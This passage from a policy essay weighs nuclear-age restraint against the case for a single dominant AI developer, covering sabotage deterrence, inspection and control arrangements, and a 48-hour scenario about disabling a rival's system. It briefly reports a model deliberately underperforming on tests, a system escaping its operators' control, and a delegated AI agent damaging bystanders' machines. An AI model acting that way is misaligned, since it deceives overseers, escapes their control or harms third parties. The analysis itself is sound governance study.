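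### Restraint with and without a rival

For most of the nuclear age, an American president who attacked the Soviet Union would have expected the Soviets to destroy the United States in return. That fear can restrain a reckless leader as well as a careful one, so presidents' restraint during those decades is weak evidence of how a leader without a rival would behave.

Better evidence comes from the four years from August 1945, when only the United States had the bomb. That period began with the only nuclear attacks in history. According to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*, Truman treated the Hiroshima bomb as a military weapon and acted as though he would use later ones the same way. He stopped the atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, and a world war is very different from peacetime rivalry, but the United States had dropped two bombs within four days when nobody could retaliate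 in kind.

The rest of the monopoly period is more encouraging. The United States did not use threats or a preventive war to remain the only nuclear power, and Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* reviews a book by George Quester on why. Gentile describes preventive war as a widespread idea that influenced postwar planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States also did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, where the enemies it was fighting had none.

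So a state can show restraint without fearing retaliation, which is the best reply to the deterrence argument. But four years is a short record. At 95% confidence, four years without an incident rule out only yearly risks above 53%. Truman also had to answer to voters, Congress and allies. Quester sees a taboo on using nuclear weapons, but no taboo yet covers most of what a dominant AI developer might do.

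A state that led in AI would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the deterrence that kept the superpowers from war. James Fearon, one of several contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks AGI will allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because nobody could test either realistically and the other side could use decoys, vary its behaviour at random and keep key systems offline.

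If Fearon is right, a leading state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. But nuclear retaliation is not a credible response to a reckless training run. It also does not protect countries without nuclear weapons or the leader's own citizens.

### Sabotage as a substitute deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to deter a would-be AI monopolist by threatening the project itself. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals could escalate through these steps:

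1. Spying on the developer's staff and facilities.
2. Secretly degrading its training runs.
3. Openly attacking its data centers over computer networks.
4. Physically attacking the data centers or their power plants.
5. Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think this deterrent already exists, because large data centers are easy to see and hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still reach it.

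If so, a dominant developer would face a deterrent after all. It would be cruder than nuclear retaliation, which threatens a state that attacks, because sabotage would threaten a developer for getting too far ahead, even if it was careful.

Rivals would also have to judge how far ahead the developer was. American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the Soviet Union's first atomic test, which had been kept secret. Rehman doubts that anything similar will reveal the first superintelligence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that stability depends on what leaders believe. A state might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to make the state's own nuclear weapons useless.

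In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out another difficulty: this kind of deterrence largely requires each project's security to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless development changes course.

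The possibility of sabotage creates a problem for supporters of a single leader. If nobody can sabotage the developer, it has plenty of time, but its rivals have lost their main way of restraining it. If rivals can still sabotage it, they keep that restraint but give the developer a reason to hurry or to hide its progress.

Inspection is the most promising way out, because a developer could let rivals see what it was doing without leaving itself open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a facility and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. But a developer nobody can stop could expel the inspectors.

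### Copying controls that took decades to build

The United States took decades to put modern safety features into even half its stockpile, and other controls came only after an accident or a scare.

A developer can copy these controls on people without repeating their history, as Anthropic did with two-party authorization. But Rehman points out that nuclear security depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. Nuclear history offers no finished design for controlling such a system.

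AI may also change faster than an organization can learn. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If a developer took ten months to investigate an incident and change its controls, its newest systems would be ahead of the one that failed by more than eight years of progress at today's pace.

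Some nuclear controls also depended on pressure from outsiders, such as the members of Congress who toured the allied bases. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would face fewer outsiders with the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. Its leaders could also undo its internal checks more easily, because they would not need them to compete.

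Supporters could answer that a government can send inspectors into a project that has no competitors, as Congress did with the military. This is true, but the inspectors would need the expertise to understand what they saw, and a single project might employ most of the people who had it.

### How alike are the decisions?

Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. The scientists could make those calculations because they understood the relevant physics.

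An AI developer has no comparable method for a new model. Barnett and Scher say that nobody knows how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They add that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, either on its own or because its developer made it do so.

Nuclear weapons are also almost never used and have one agreed commander, while a developer uses its models every day and may have several people claiming final authority. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including who should lead a national AI project and what chain of command should detect and respond to danger.

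A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, whereas Rehman expects people to take time to recognize superintelligence. A developer that promised to stop at superintelligence might pass it without noticing.

Supporters can fairly reply that presidents also plan for a decision whose consequences nobody can calculate, because no one knows how far a nuclear war would escalate. Frequent use also lets AI developers learn from small mistakes, while no missile crew has ever carried out its main task. But this advantage is much smaller for the decisions most like a nuclear strike, which are rare and drastic acts such as using a model against a rival, because a developer can rehearse them only in simulation.

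### Whether a lead relieves the pressure

A developer with no close competitor has less reason to cut corners. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences may get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable, so a secret lead could be dangerous even if it gave the developer more time.

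Forethought makes a less obvious point in favour of a lead. A country that speeds up now may be able to slow down later, when AI has become about as capable as people and a pause would do the most good. But Forethought doubts that merging Western projects would reliably create such a lead:

- China might merge its own projects, and try harder to steal the Western project's model weights.
- China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which is central to the production of AI chips.
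- More bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas might slow the merged project.
- A government that had merged the projects to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. It is very uncertain about this and warns against being confident that centralization would be good.

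Suppose that competing companies have a 20% chance of losing control of their systems, and that a single project with more time would have a 10% chance. The single project is safer only if it adds less than ten percentage points of risk from war and abuse of power combined. Forethought expects the added risk to be large, and it expects the benefit to be small, partly because regulation could limit the harm from competition.

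Katzke and Futerman think that leading the race to superintelligence invites attack. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have as much reason to stop the project as the leader has to start it. They can shrink the lead by stealing the leader's work, and may use force if they can't steal it. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which states that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

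They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, that threshold would rise to one in two. A state that thought it could win safely would give racing alone a much higher score, and the case for restraint could disappear.

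The argument that a lead invites attack applies only to a lead that threatens other states' survival. Rivals have less reason to attack a company with a modest commercial lead, and Barnett and Scher agree that private development alarms China less than a government project would. But a modest lead gives the company less time, and rivals may not believe that the lead is modest.

Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of four possible futures. These are their own judgments, which reflect MIRI's pessimism about controlling superintelligence.

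| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI development, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project is better than lightly regulated companies only at preventing misuse. The two are rated equally bad for loss of control, so Barnett and Scher do not expect a lead to reduce that risk much. Someone who thinks the technical problem is easier than they do could accept the rest of the table and still prefer the project. The ways they say the project could fail include a leader using AI to seize power, which concerns the never requirement, and a leader failing to use AI because people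 fear abuse, which concerns the always requirement.

A leader might plan to hold its monopoly briefly and then share control, but sharing gets harder once it has something to give up. The Stimson Center recounts that after the war, Truman would have had to persuade Americans to give away an expensive weapon in return for Stalin's promise not to build one, just as news of Soviet spying came out.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the possibility of AGI leading to a world government makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to share control of the first AGI project from the start. Each country would have fixed voting power, and the arrangement would be temporary. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. This would give up some of a single leader's speed in exchange for outside approval, and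 a crisis would show how much the lost speed matters.

### A decision with 48 hours to make

Suppose a dominant developer learns that a rival will connect a new system to the internet in 48 hours. Leaked test results suggest that the system escapes its operators' control. The developer's own model might be able to disable the system before it goes online, and someone has to decide whether to allow the attempt.

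TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that a state might rationally threaten cyberattacks on a rival's data centers if the rival were about to achieve superintelligence. The same reasoning would justify attacks on the dominant developer, whose systems probably look at least as dangerous to outsiders.

The developer could also warn the rival. In this example, a warning has a 40% chance of persuading the rival to delay until the system is safe. An immediate attack has a 50% chance of stopping the system, but an attack after the rival ignores a warning has only a 30% chance, because the rival will be on guard. Any attack also has a 5% chance of causing a disaster of its own, such as a war. The table compares the choices when the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, and the final column shows the results for a 30% chance.

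| Choice | Disaster from the rival's system | Disaster from the attack | Total | Total if the system's risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Attack at once | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Only warn the rival | 6% | 0% | 6% | 18% |
| Warn, then attack if the rival goes ahead | 4.2% | 3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |

On these invented figures, an attack after a failed warning is worthwhile only if the rival's system has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Nobody could reliably tell 10% from 30% in two days, so the decision depends heavily on who makes the estimate and what they stand to gain.

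Under assertive control, the model stays locked until the chief executive authorizes its use. An intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, whereas forty-eight hours is long enough to wake the chief executive, check the leak and warn the rival. The "always" requirement may still fail if the chief executive can't be reached, or if the few people able to run the model have never rehearsed. A reckless order is the more likely failure, and locks would not stop it. The chief executive would benefit from crippling a competitor and might estimate the risk at 30% when a disinterested person would say 10%.

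Under delegative control, a security team or an AI agent already has permission to disable dangerous systems, so it could act within an hour even if an attack had cut off headquarters. That speed has little value here, because attacking at once is never the best choice in the table. The security team may also lack authority to negotiate with the rival. A zealous officer could treat permission to stop attacks on the developer as permission to disable a system that has attacked no one, and an AI agent could damage a bystander's machines while trying to reach its target.

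Limiting the permission to defence avoids most of these failures. Staff could use the first hours to disconnect exposed systems and prepare for the rival's system to escape, but someone else would still have to decide whether to attack.

Under joint approval, the model stays locked until the chief executive and an outside key holder, such as a government agency, both agree. The key holder can ask whether the leak is genuine and whether anyone has warned the rival. It can also contact the rival's government, which a company may be unable to do. But this arrangement can fail in several ways:

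- The key holder may not answer in time. If there were three outside bodies and each had an independent 90% chance of answering within 48 hours, all three would answer 73% of the time, and at least two of them 97% of the time.
- The key holder may see only the developer's evidence, so one forged document could deceive everyone.
- The key holder may share the developer's motives. An American agency might be neutral between two American companies, but probably not between an American company and a Chinese one.

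The coalition that Forethought proposes would have more varied interests than a single government. It might also need more than two days, unless its members had agreed in advance on what evidence would justify an attack.

The rules also have to specify what happens if the key holder has not answered by the deadline. If silence counts as consent, the chief executive can avoid the check by asking in the last hour, but if it counts as refusal, the developer may have to stand by during a disaster it could have prevented. By the table's figures, refusal is the better default when the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but it adds 2.4 percentage points of risk when the chance is 30%. That added risk is reasonable to accept in order to prevent one frightened or self-interested person from starting a conflict, and the developer can reduce the risk by asking in the first hour.
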